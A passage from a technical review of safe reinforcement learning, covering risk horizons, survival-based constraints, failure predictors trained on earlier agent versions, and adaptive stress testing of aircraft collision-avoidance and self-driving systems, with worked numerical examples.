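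| Three-step horizon | 275 | 207 | 68 |
| Q-learning without the risk estimate | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

Training stopped at a success rate of 75%, so about a quarter of the episodes in either run had to be failures. The agent with the three-step horizon had fewer failures because it reached that rate 36 episodes sooner, so its lower count is not separate evidence of safety. With only one agent per setting, the difference could be chance. The much larger gap between these two agents and the Q-learning agent doesn't show the value of a longer horizon either, because both could see danger up to three steps away, while the Q-learning agent had to discover it by getting caught.

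Mitta and colleagues think the extra step probably helped the agent leave dangerous situations before they became inescapable. They also suggest that it may have worked like a stricter limit, because a longer horizon raises risk estimates. If each step carries a 1% chance of failure, for example, the risk is about 2% over two steps and 3% over three. So when risks are small, going from two steps to three at a limit of 0.33 is roughly like keeping two steps and lowering the limit to 0.22.

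An experiment could separate the two explanations by running agents with both horizons many times at several limits, then comparing settings that block the same share of actions. Equal failure rates at the same share would mean the longer horizon adds only strictness, whereas fewer failures by the three-step agent would mean it is better at choosing which actions to block. The researchers could also build a corridor where the fatal action always leads to failure on the third step. Once a two-step agent has learned where its actions lead, it would estimate the risk of that action as zero, so no limit above zero would block the action.

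A stricter limit doesn't always make the agent safer. In another of their experiments, an agent had to cross a slippery bridge, looking two steps ahead and starting with no knowledge of where its actions led. It failed in about 11% of 500 episodes with a limit of 0.33, but in 28% of 1,500 episodes with a limit of 0.01. Near the edge, every action looked too risky, so it picked one at random and, if nothing bad happened, kept repeating it. In one run, it stayed beside the danger until it slipped off. For an agent that started with accurate knowledge, however, lowering the limit from 0.01 to 0.0033 reduced failures from 14.4 to 1.1 per 500 episodes. The Pacman agents had no such knowledge, so it is unclear whether a lower limit would have helped them.

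### Warning a walking robot before it falls

Ju and colleagues tried much longer horizons for their four-legged robot's safety critic, which worked best at 25 steps. They label a recorded state unsafe if the robot fails within the horizon, and they give more weight to labels closer to the failure because they consider those labels more reliable. A state n steps before the failure has a weight of 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.28 at 25 steps and 0.08 at 50. Doubling the horizon from 25 to 50 steps therefore adds examples that hardly influence the critic. This may be one reason the 50-step version was no better. Ju and colleagues also suspect overfitting to the training conditions.

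They also compared their critic with a predictor based on SafeFall, an earlier method that labels only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. When the robot received random pushes on flat ground, their critic predicted failures 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for the SafeFall predictor. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17 steps. The critic missed fewer failures on flat ground (8% versus 17%) but raised more false alarms (7% versus 2%). These error rates cover only the last five steps, so they don't show how reliable the earliest warnings were.

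The critic's warnings came 30 steps ahead on average, which is longer than the 25-step horizon. If the critic used that horizon in this test (the paper's list of settings gives 5), it gave some warnings at states that were labeled safe. Those warnings may still have been useful, because a robot can become unsteady more than 25 steps before it fails. But the critic can only give such early warnings if the early states resemble the later, dangerous ones.

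That makes the method poorly suited to long delays with no visible symptoms. Like the fear radius, it labels every state before the horizon as safe, including the fatal turn if the corridor is much longer than 25 steps.

### Violations that shorten the future

A designer can also let the horizon depend on how the agent behaves. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from a familiar interpretation of discounting. A discount factor of 0.9 gives the same values as an undiscounted task that has a 10% chance of ending after every step. In their method, violating a limit lowers the chance of continuing. For a violation of size c, that chance is multiplied by

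α = exp(−λc)

where λ sets how severely a violation counts. The agent then learns with the reward αr instead of r and the discount factor αγ instead of γ. With λ = 0.2, a violation of size 5 gives α = 0.37, so the agent keeps only 37% of the reward for that step and of the value of everything after it. The simulation itself can carry on.

Milosevic and colleagues used this to train three simulated human bodies to walk, the most complex with 90 muscles. Limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force on the feet determined α. On all three bodies, the realism of the best gaits was within two percentage points of that achieved by an established method. With the 90-muscle body, the new method reached its best result after 21 million steps, while the established one took 90 million. On eight standard safety tasks, the new method had far fewer violations than an unconstrained agent, but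 it did not always meet the cost limit. In one navigation task, neither version met the limit after a million steps, but one did after three million.

None of these experiments tests a long delay, because the agent receives a signal at the step where it exceeds a limit. At the junction, the method would do worse than an ordinary penalty. The theory requires rewards of at least zero, so the crash can't have a reward of −10. It instead has α = 0, which removes all later reward, but nothing comes after the crash, so the short path keeps its full value of 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the long path is worth only 0.70, so the agent chooses the short path and crashes. With a penalty of 10 and the same discount factor, it chose the long path.

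Milosevic and colleagues allow for a constant survival bonus at every step. Suppose an agent that takes the long path collects this bonus forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 0.09 per step is enough to make it choose the long path. At 0.7, the bonus has to be just over 10, because the agent discounts the future bonuses it would lose as heavily as it would discount a penalty.

The size of the harm also matters less than it would in a simple sum of costs. With λ = 0.2, a 1% chance of a violation of size 10 reduces the survival probability by 0.86 percentage points, and a 1% chance of a violation a hundred times larger reduces it by 1 point. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the survival probability can stay the same while the expected total cost grows without limit. They add that the method discourages dangerous actions without prohibiting them.

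### What a longer horizon costs

An agent that plans with a learned model feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, so errors build up. Thomas and Luo give this as a reason to prefer short horizons. If the model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, its predictions are right 90% of the time at ten steps, 61% at 50, and 37% at 100. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an action can violate a limit in reality even when the model predicts that it satisfies them all. Because their penalty accounts for the model's uncertainty, it can make an agent more careful where predictions are poor, but it can't identify which distant path is fatal.

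Learning from recorded outcomes avoids the need for a model but makes the labels noisier. Whether a robot falls within the next 50 steps depends on the pushes, slips and decisions along the way, so the same state may lead to a fall one time and not the next. If each step carries a 1% chance of failure, the probability of failing is 5% over five steps and 39% over 50. The variance of a single label rises from 0.047 to 0.239, so the agent needs about five times as many examples to estimate the probability with the same absolute precision. If the policy changes while the agent collects these examples, the older ones also become misleading.

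A critic that learns from its own next estimate, as Q-learning does, has a similar problem. If each update is off by up to e, the errors can add up to e/(1 − γ), which is 10e at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100e at 0.99. The signal from a catastrophe that is sure to happen on the fiftieth step also grows, from 0.006 at 0.9 to 0.61 at 0.99. The signal is largest relative to the possible error at a discount factor of 0.98, where 1/(1 − γ) equals the delay of 50 steps. Even there, each update must be accurate to within about 0.007 for the signal to exceed the worst-case error. At 0.999, the signal is close to 1, but the updates would have to be about eight times as accurate.

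Longer horizons also require more computation. With five possible actions, there are 125 sequences of three actions and almost ten million sequences of ten. Mitta and colleagues' agent avoids listing them by working backwards through the states, but it must still include every state it could reach within the horizon and be able to sense which of them are unsafe. Ju and colleagues do most of the computation during training. Their filter checks only how an action changes the critic's score at the next step and then applies a simple formula, whereas a filter that plans over the whole horizon usually must solve a larger optimisation problem each time the robot moves.

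## Finding rare failures with a predictor trained on weaker agents

An agent that has learned to avoid most catastrophes is hard to test because it seldom fails. The usual test is to run the agent from random starting conditions and count the failures. If the agent fails with probability p per run, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is about 37% after 1/p runs, 14% after 2/p runs, and 5% after 3/p runs.

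*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker that believes the harm of one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive its self-driving car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth releasing. Simulated tests can also take too long. One of the paper's simulated agents failed about once in 110,000 episodes after training for fewer than 300,000. A tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent was trained on, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

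Their solution is a failure predictor, a network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from given starting conditions. The tester then runs the agent only from starting conditions where the estimate is high.

### Learning from earlier versions of the agent

The predictor f takes a starting condition x, such as the shape of a race track, and returns the probability that the episode ends in failure. If f were exact, it would equal the undiscounted long-term risk ρ of the starting state. The predictor learns directly from the outcome of each episode, so information about failures doesn't have to travel back one step at a time.

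The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples to train the predictor. It failed much more often while it was still learning, and the training log records the starting condition and outcome of each episode, so Uesato and colleagues train the predictor on this log. They add a second input, θ, which describes how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. They leave out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often.

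A simple case shows how a weak agent's failures can help. Suppose that the risk is the product of two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

Here g measures how difficult the starting condition is, and h measures how weak the agent is. If an earlier version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the predictor gets 1,000 times as many failures to learn g from. It may estimate h poorly for the final agent, but this doesn't change the ranking of starting conditions, because h multiplies the risk of each one by the same number. Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, but the method only assumes that they come close enough for the ranking to be useful.

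### Searching for a failure

To find a failure, the tester draws many random starting conditions, scores them all with the predictor and runs the agent from the one with the highest score. The tester repeats this with new draws until the agent fails. Scoring a starting condition takes almost no time compared with running an episode. Using new draws gives some protection against the predictor's errors, because the predictor may have misjudged the starting condition with the highest score overall.

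Uesato and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with five agents for each:

- **Driving:** The agent drives a car in a racing simulator, and any collision with a wall is a failure. Twelve numbers describe the track. Each agent trained for about 270,000 episodes on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which made failures about 20 times rarer. The search scored 1,000 tracks for each run.
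- **Humanoid:** The agent has to keep a simulated human body standing for up to 1,000 steps, and it fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The starting condition is a pose. Training took about 275,000 episodes. The search scored 10,000 poses for each run.

They compared the search with random testing and with a replay method that reruns the starts that led to failures in training. The table shows the expected number of episodes until the first failure, with the median across the five agents followed by the range in brackets.

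| Task | Predictor | Random testing | Replay | Reduction compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | no failures | 198-fold (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 3,100-fold (2,100–3,800) |

The savings in time are smaller because the predictor also needs training. In the median case, the search took about a minute for Driving and six minutes for Humanoid, while random testing took 2.7 hours and 77 hours. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for Driving and 61 times faster for Humanoid.

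The reductions also depend on how rare the failures are. If an episode fails with probability p, random testing needs an average of 1/p episodes to find a failure. Any search needs at least one, so it can't reduce the number by more than a factor of 1/p. The 3,100-fold reduction was possible only because the humanoid failed so rarely. The driving search was closer to its limit, finding one failure in every five episodes.

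The replay results show that the tester needs a predictor, not just a list of old failures. In Driving, fewer than 20 of the tracks that had caused failures in training could occur in the test, and the final agents passed them all. One of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every pose from which it had fallen in training, but it still fell from other poses.

### Estimating how often the agent fails

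The failure rate during the search is far higher than it would be in normal use, because the tester deliberately picks dangerous starts. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, a standard statistical method that gives less weight to cases the tester has oversampled.

The tester draws a random start x and accepts it with probability √f(x), or else draws again. After T runs from accepted starts, the estimated failure rate is

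P̂ = (Z / T) Σ Cₜ / √f(xₜ)

where Cₜ is 1 if run t ended in failure and 0 otherwise. Z is the average of √f over a large number of random starts, which the tester can calculate without running the agent.

The weights remove the bias because they cancel the change in how often each start is sampled. If start x has frequency P(x) in normal use, its frequency in the test is P(x)√f(x)/Z, and each failure from it counts as Z/√f(x). The average contribution of x to the estimate is the product of its test frequency, the agent's true failure probability from x, and this weight. √f(x) and Z cancel, leaving P(x) times the failure probability, and summing over all starts gives the true failure rate. This holds for any f above zero, so a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but leaves it correct on average.

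Suppose 1% of starts are hard. The agent fails once in 100 runs from a hard start and once in a million from an easy one, so its true failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. With an exact predictor, the tester accepts hard starts with probability 0.1 and easy ones with probability 0.001, so about half of the test runs begin from a hard start. The agent fails in about 0.5% of all the test runs, fifty times the true rate. Hard starts are fifty times as common as in normal use and easy starts about half as common, so the tester counts each failure from a hard start as 1/50 of a failure and each failure from an easy start as 2.

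The square root gives the least noisy estimate when the outcome is partly random. If each start fully determined its outcome, it would be better to test starts in proportion to f itself.

The experiments measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value, with 95% reliability. In Driving, weighted sampling needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. In Humanoid, weighted sampling needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000. This 34-fold saving is much smaller than the 3,100-fold saving for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate requires accounting for all the ways in which the agent fails.

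The estimates can also help choose which version of an agent to use. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so the tester could not rank them. With weighted sampling, the tester could pick a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the last version would have been a poor choice.

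### When a strong agent has a failure of its own

The method assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to earlier versions. Suppose the agent in the example above has developed a new weakness late in training. It fails one time in ten from 0.1% of starts, all of which the predictor rates as easy. This doubles the true failure rate to about 2 in 10,000.

The search will almost certainly miss the new weakness. Among 1,000 random starts, about ten are hard, and the tester always runs one of those, so it quickly finds other failures. Weighted sampling also does badly because only about five of 10,000 runs begin from the affected starts, half as many as in random testing. There is a 60% chance that none of these runs fails, in which case the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average because it is too high in the remaining cases.

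Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered the agents' failures, since large gaps would have made the estimates much noisier. They checked the estimates against the true rates, measured with up to 20 million random episodes. This is good evidence that the predictor didn't miss most of the failures, but an estimate that is off by half would still pass a test that allows errors of up to a factor of three.

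They suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find at least several failures. This takes at most twice as long as random testing alone. It protects against a poor predictor when failures are fairly common, but not when the new failure is so rare that random testing would miss it too.

### Do strong agents fail where weak ones did?

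*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a testing tool that relies on the same assumption. Indago discards the earliest part of the training log, because an agent that acts at random often fails whatever the start. It then gradually changes a start to raise its predicted risk, rather than only ranking random starts. It found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' ranking method on three tasks: parking a car, keeping a humanoid walking, and driving along a track. Its predictors were inaccurate. In parking, only 24% of the starts they flagged had led to a failure, and they missed 83% of the failures. They were still useful for testing, where false alarms do little harm.

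Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct check in *DreamTest*. They took starts from the training logs of agents for the same three tasks and ran the final agents from them. The table shows how many outcomes changed. Its last two columns show how well a predictor like Indago's ranked starts it had not seen in training. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a failing start above a passing one, so guessing would score 0.5.

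| Task | Starts rerun | Failure became a pass | Pass became a failure | Score on logged outcomes | Score on final agent's outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 0.648 | 0.684 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 0.705 | 0.710 |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 0.696 | 0.690 |

By a rough calculation from these figures, between 30% and 60% of the final agents' failures came from starts that an earlier version had passed. This doesn't necessarily count against the assumption, because Xu and colleagues ran each start only once, and an agent that fails half the time from a given start will often get a different result on a second run, even if it hasn't changed. Chance alone would turn about as many passes into failures as failures into passes, which is what happened with the humanoid. In parking, many failures became passes, which suggests that the agent had improved.

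Although the predictor learned from earlier versions of the agent, its scores ranked the final agent's failures about as well as the logged ones. For these three agents, weak versions were a reasonable guide to where the strong version would fail. But the agents failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of episodes, so the result may not hold for an agent that fails once in 110,000.

A predictor can also lead the tester to the same failure repeatedly. In one driving test by Xu and colleagues, a search that modified known failures produced about 37 failures in 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the log. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extends Indago to look for starts that have a high predicted risk and also differ from those already chosen. This extension found up to 83% more distinct failures in driving and 40% more in parking, but it still relies on a predictor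 trained on earlier versions of the agent.

### When the danger arises during the episode

The predictor can learn from failures that happen long after the start, because it is trained on the outcome of the whole episode. But it doesn't help when the start doesn't reveal the danger. Suppose that a sudden push knocks the humanoid over in one episode out of 100,000, whatever its starting pose. Every start then has the same risk, so finding a failure takes 100,000 episodes on average, even with a perfect predictor. The weights in the estimate all equal 1, so the estimate is an ordinary average. Likewise, at the junction, an agent that always starts at the gate and tosses a coin has a risk of 0.5 in every episode, and the predictor can't predict which episodes will end in the corridor.

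One partial remedy is to start the agent in the middle of a task. Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from recordings of another agent, so a pose could already be unstable. To make sure every pose was recoverable, they left out recordings that ended in a fall. Adaptive stress testing also lets the tester choose the disturbances during the episode.

In other cases, the starting condition does determine much of the risk, but only through a long chain of events. For example, a track's shape is fixed from the start, but whether the car leaves the road depends on how it enters each bend. Xu and colleagues therefore train a model to predict the whole episode, including the agent's actions, from its starting condition. They use it to simulate several episodes for each start and average the predicted risk of failure.

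To test whether the imagined episodes help, they kept the same trained model but predicted failure directly from its summary of the start. They scored each version on how well it ranked failing starts first, with 1 as a perfect score. In driving, the score fell from 0.393 to 0.177 without the imagined episodes, not far above the 0.115 expected from a random order. In parking, it fell from 0.156 to 0.121. For the humanoid, it hardly changed (0.210 and 0.205), probably because the initial pose largely determines whether the robot keeps its balance.

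The full method also found more failures. When each method could run the agent 50 times from its highest-ranked starts, the full method, which uses imagined episodes, found an average of 12.2 new failures in driving, compared with 6.4 for an Indago-style predictor and fewer than one for random testing. But the model still sees only the starting condition, so it can predict that a car will enter a bend too fast, but not which episode will contain a rare random push.

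### What a rough guess about risk can save

*Online Learning 2: Bandit learning with catastrophes* analyzes theoretically how good a guess about dangerous situations has to be. It credits the idea to Jessica Taylor. It uses a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and immediately sees the result. Each option is a complete policy. During an exploration phase, catastrophes do no harm, for example because they happen in simulation. The learner then has to pick one policy for real use.

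The payoff of policy i on input x is

M(x, i) = R(x, i) − C(x, i) / τ

where R is the reward, between 0 and b, and C is the risk of a catastrophe. The risk tolerance τ is very small, so a catastrophe costs an enormous amount. If the learner samples inputs as they occur in normal use, the number of exploration steps it needs to come within ε of the best policy, with probability 1 − δ, is of the order of

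K (b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε²

The term 1/τ makes this number huge, because the learner has to sample many inputs before it meets the rare ones that matter.

Each policy also has a risk distribution, which shows how likely each input is to be the cause when that policy produces a catastrophe. The learner doesn't know this distribution, but it has a guess. The guess contains a "grain of truth" if it gives every input at least 1/a of its true probability, for some known number a. The learner samples inputs from the guess to measure risk, corrects for the oversampling with weights, and limits the penalty from any one sample to a(ε + b). The number of steps is then of the order of

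K (b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ) / ε²

The formula no longer includes the risk tolerance, τ. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, τ = 10⁻⁶ and a = 100, the squared term falls from about a million squared to 111 squared, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 80 million.

Limiting the penalty is safe as long as the grain-of-truth assumption holds. If a policy's average penalty is below ε + b, no single sample can exceed the limit, so the estimate is unaffected. If the average is higher, the penalties still average at least ε + b after the limit is applied, which makes the policy worse than a risk-free one. The analysis assumes that a risk-free policy exists.

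A vague guess slows learning. If a is ten times larger, the learner needs up to a hundred times as many steps, and once a approaches 1/τ, the guess saves no time. A reader asked in the comments whether the number of steps must grow with the square of a, and someone replied that it almost certainly need not.

The guarantee can fail if the guess is worse than the learner assumes. Suppose one input causes all of a policy's catastrophes, and the guess gives this input a probability of 1 in 10,000 while the learner assumes a = 100. The limit on each penalty is 110, so the estimated average penalty is only 0.011, however large the true one is. The learner may then choose a policy that causes catastrophes in use. If the guess gives the input a probability of zero, the learner never detects the danger.

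The failure predictor is a practical version of such a guess, and it gives too little probability to inputs on which only the strong agent fails. When the humanoid predictor found no similar pose in the log, it moved its estimated probability of failure towards 50% so that unfamiliar poses didn't look safe. This is only a partial safeguard, because it doesn't help if the new failure begins from a familiar pose.

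*Online Learning 2* acknowledges that a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and input may be very difficult to find. Its method also depends on an exploration phase in which catastrophes are harmless. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut study a learner that has no such phase and whose mistakes can be arbitrarily harmful. For each input, the learner can act or abstain. It acts only if the input is within a trusted region and the evidence so far does not show that acting is harmful. The analysis assumes that similar inputs lead to similar rewards, which may not be true at the entrance to a dead end.

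## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the likeliest path to a failure

A predictor that scores only starting conditions can't find a failure caused by a sudden push halfway through an episode. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats testing as a reinforcement learning problem. The tester, a learning program, sets the disturbances at every step of a simulation, such as a pilot's manoeuvres, sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. The system under test reacts as it normally would, and the tester receives a reward when that system fails.

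Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure, because finding any failure at all would be too easy. In most traffic simulations, an oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment and cause a crash that nobody could have avoided.

### The reward, term by term

Let xₜ be the disturbance at step t, and p(xₜ | sₜ) its probability in state sₜ according to a model of the surroundings. The problem is to

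maximise Π p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure

where the product runs over all steps before the end. The tester's reward has three terms:

- **During the run:** log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step. Likely disturbances cost little and unlikely ones cost a lot.
- **At the end, after a failure:** a fixed reward R_E, whatever the severity of the failure.
- **At the end, without a failure:** −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to a failure. If the designer has no such measure, a large constant penalty takes its place.

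Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among all runs that fail, the most probable one has the highest total. Lee and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 because discounting would give late disturbances less weight than early ones, and the most probable failure might then not have the highest total. R_E and the penalty must also be large enough together that an unlikely failure scores higher than an ordinary run without a failure.

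Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the most likely failure gives a bound, since no other failure is more likely. But the bound applies to single sequences of events, not to kinds of failure. Suppose that one sequence, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, makes a car crash, while any of 10,000 others, each with a probability of 1 in a million, makes it skid off the road. Skidding is ten times as likely overall, but the method returns the crash. This puts slow failures at a particular disadvantage, because a longer run can usually unfold in more ways, each of them less probable. The bound also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and the researchers warn that it can settle on a local one.

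### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots always obeyed the system, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The tester controlled what the pilots did the rest of the time. Each run lasted up to 50 one-second steps.

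The US aviation authority supplied the system as a compiled program that did not reveal its internal state. The tester therefore chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step instead of setting the disturbances directly. The same sequence of seeds reproduces the same run, so the tester can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. However, neighbouring seeds can produce entirely different disturbances, so the tester can't improve a run by adjusting a seed slightly.

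Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the seeds. The search keeps a tree of the seed sequences it has tried and the average total reward that followed each one. On every run, it follows promising or little-tried branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new branch, and picks the remaining seeds at random. It then updates the averages along the path.

Adaptive stress testing found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using a fixed starting position and 2,000 runs for each encounter. It found 25 near collisions in 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs each. Ordinary random testing found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. When a search finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed it.

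The tester was trying to cause failures from starting positions that were already likely to lead to one, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In about six million simulated encounters with a later version of ACAS X, the probability of a near collision was about 1 in 5,700.

The search's main output is the complete path to each failure, which engineers can replay to see where things went wrong. In one encounter, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted to an instruction to climb. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, climbed as instructed, and the two nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter. In several encounters between three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages about which should climb, and none gained any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

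Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. Among these runs, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, from ten starting positions, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22 starting positions.

### Why a distant failure is hard to find

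The tester has the same difficulty as an agent learning to avoid a delayed catastrophe, although the tester is trying to cause one. It learns only at the end of a run whether it has caused a failure. It is rewarded at every step for choosing likely disturbances, but this reward doesn't show it how to cause a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, argue that the reward may even lead the tester away from failures, because a well-designed system fails only after a series of unlikely events.

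A small example shows the effect. A run has ten steps, and at each step the tester chooses either a normal disturbance, which has probability 0.9, or an unusual one, which has probability 0.1. The system fails only if all ten disturbances are unusual, and a failure earns the tester a reward of 50. For runs without a failure, the table compares a constant penalty of 50 with a miss-distance penalty of 5 for each normal disturbance.

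| Unusual disturbances | Total with constant penalty | Total with miss distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −51.1 | −51.1 |
| 5 | −62.0 | −37.0 |
| 9 | −70.8 | −25.8 |
| 10 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

With the constant penalty, each step towards the failure lowers the total by 2.2, except the last, which raises it by almost 98. A tester that has never reached the failure will therefore learn to choose only normal disturbances. If it samples disturbances at their natural frequency, it will reach the failure once in ten billion runs. With the miss distance, every step towards the failure raises the total, because the step adds 5 and the unusual disturbance subtracts only 2.2. A gain of only 2 per step would not be enough.

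The aircraft study's settings allowed the tree search to try about 320 different seeds for the first step over 2,000 runs. An even split would have given each seed about six runs, which is enough to plan the next few steps but not 50. The search concentrates on the better branches, but it still leaves most of a long run to chance.

### When distance is a poor guide

The miss distance, which measures how far apart two objects are, may not show how close a run came to a failure. Suppose a car stops for every pedestrian it can see, so a collision can happen only if the pedestrian walks back behind a parked van and then runs out. Each run without a collision is penalised 10,000 plus 1,000 per metre of miss distance. A run that ends with the pedestrian waiting at the kerb, two metres from the car, scores −12,000. A run that ends with the pedestrian behind the van, six metres away, scores −16,000,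 although it was only a few steps from a collision. The tester therefore learns to keep the pedestrian at the kerb.

Even without a detour, the measure can rank runs in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point, but a near collision is defined by separate limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 510 feet apart are 10 feet short of a near collision. If one flies 150 feet directly above the other, they are 50 feet short, but the tester scores that run higher because the straight-line distance is much smaller.

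It is unclear how often this causes a search to fail. The aircraft study found one near collision in which an aircraft turned away from the other and turned back after eight seconds, and another in which the two started out heading away from each other. Neither shows that the search could discover a long detour, because the first detour was short and the second was part of the starting position. The long-term risk of each state would be a better guide than distance, since it would rise as soon as the pedestrian stepped behind the van. But to estimate that risk, the tester needs examples of failures, and can't get them from weaker versions of the agent, as a predictor can, when only a single finished system is available.

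### Pedestrians at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The tester controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrians' position and speed. The penalty for a run without a collision included the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The paper compared the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. In the table, a total closer to zero means a more likely collision.

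| Pedestrians, with starting distance from the centre of the car's lane | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Total reward, tree search | Total reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, 4 m | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two, 2 m and 5 m | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

In every scenario, the neural network found more likely paths to a collision than the tree search did. Much of the difference came from sensor errors. The tree search left small errors at every step, which together made the whole path less likely, while the network learned to remove errors that weren't needed to cause a collision.

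The number of steps is less informative. Koren and colleagues multiplied the tree search's average number of steps to a collision by 100 because they thought a reliable result required 100 repetitions. A single tree search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps in the three scenarios. Compared with a single search, the network was 6 and 16 times as efficient in two scenarios, but the tree search found a collision much sooner in the other.

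Only one of the three scenarios revealed a fault in the car. When the pedestrian started four metres away, the car did not react until the pedestrian was already on the road, which left it little time to brake. Koren and colleagues suggest that the car should also monitor the area beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision.

### Storing promising states and returning to them

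Koren and Kochenderfer wanted to find failures without a distance measure, because designing one may be difficult or impossible. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore saves states it has reached, returns to one of them and explores at random from there, so it doesn't have to reach that state by chance again. On the ten-step bridge, an agent that could save its farthest square and resume from there would need about two tries per step, or about 20 in all, instead of about 1,000 attempts from the beginning.

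The tester has no access to the simulator's internal state, so it labels each stored entry with the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. It returns to an entry by replaying all the disturbances that led to it. It is more likely to select entries that have a high estimated value or that it has rarely visited. When a new run reaches a label already in the store, the new entry replaces the old one if it has a better score or a shorter path.

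This labelling has a weakness when the decisive disturbance comes early. Two runs that differ at step 5 share a label at step 30 if their disturbances at step 30 are similar. The tester may then discard the run that was heading for a failure, because the other run's disturbances have been more likely so far.

After finding a failure, the tester uses the backwards algorithm to look for a likelier version of it. The algorithm trains a neural network starting from the last step of the failed run, where the reward is close, and then from earlier and earlier steps until it covers the whole run. Koren and Kochenderfer applied this to the failures found by all three search methods.

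The experiment compared Go-Explore, the tree search and a neural network on three versions of the pedestrian crossing, with 100 rounds of search for each method. Every run lasted five simulated seconds.

| Version | Pedestrian's starting distance | Distance in the reward | Steps | Neural network | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 m | yes | 50 | failure found | failure found | failure found |
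| Medium | 6 m | no | 50 | none | failure found | failure found |
| Hard | 6 m | no | 100 | none | none | failure found |

The neural network found the likeliest failure in the easy version, where Go-Explore did worst. In the medium version, the tree search found a likelier failure than Go-Explore. The backwards algorithm raised the likelihood of every failure, although its 100 extra rounds used batches ten times as large as those in the original search.

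Comparing the easy and medium versions doesn't isolate the effect of removing the distance measure from the reward, because the pedestrian also started farther away in the medium version. Average disturbances were enough to cause a collision in the easy version, while the other versions required unlikely ones. The neural network might therefore have failed in the medium version even if its reward had included the distance.

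The medium and hard versions make a cleaner comparison because both cover the same five seconds from the same starting position, but the hard version divides them into twice as many steps. That change alone was enough to keep the tree search from finding a failure, so the delay that matters to a tester is the number of choices before the failure rather than the elapsed time. Holding each disturbance for several steps might help, since it would shorten the search, but it would miss failures that depend on quick changes.

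### One kind of failure, found 25 times

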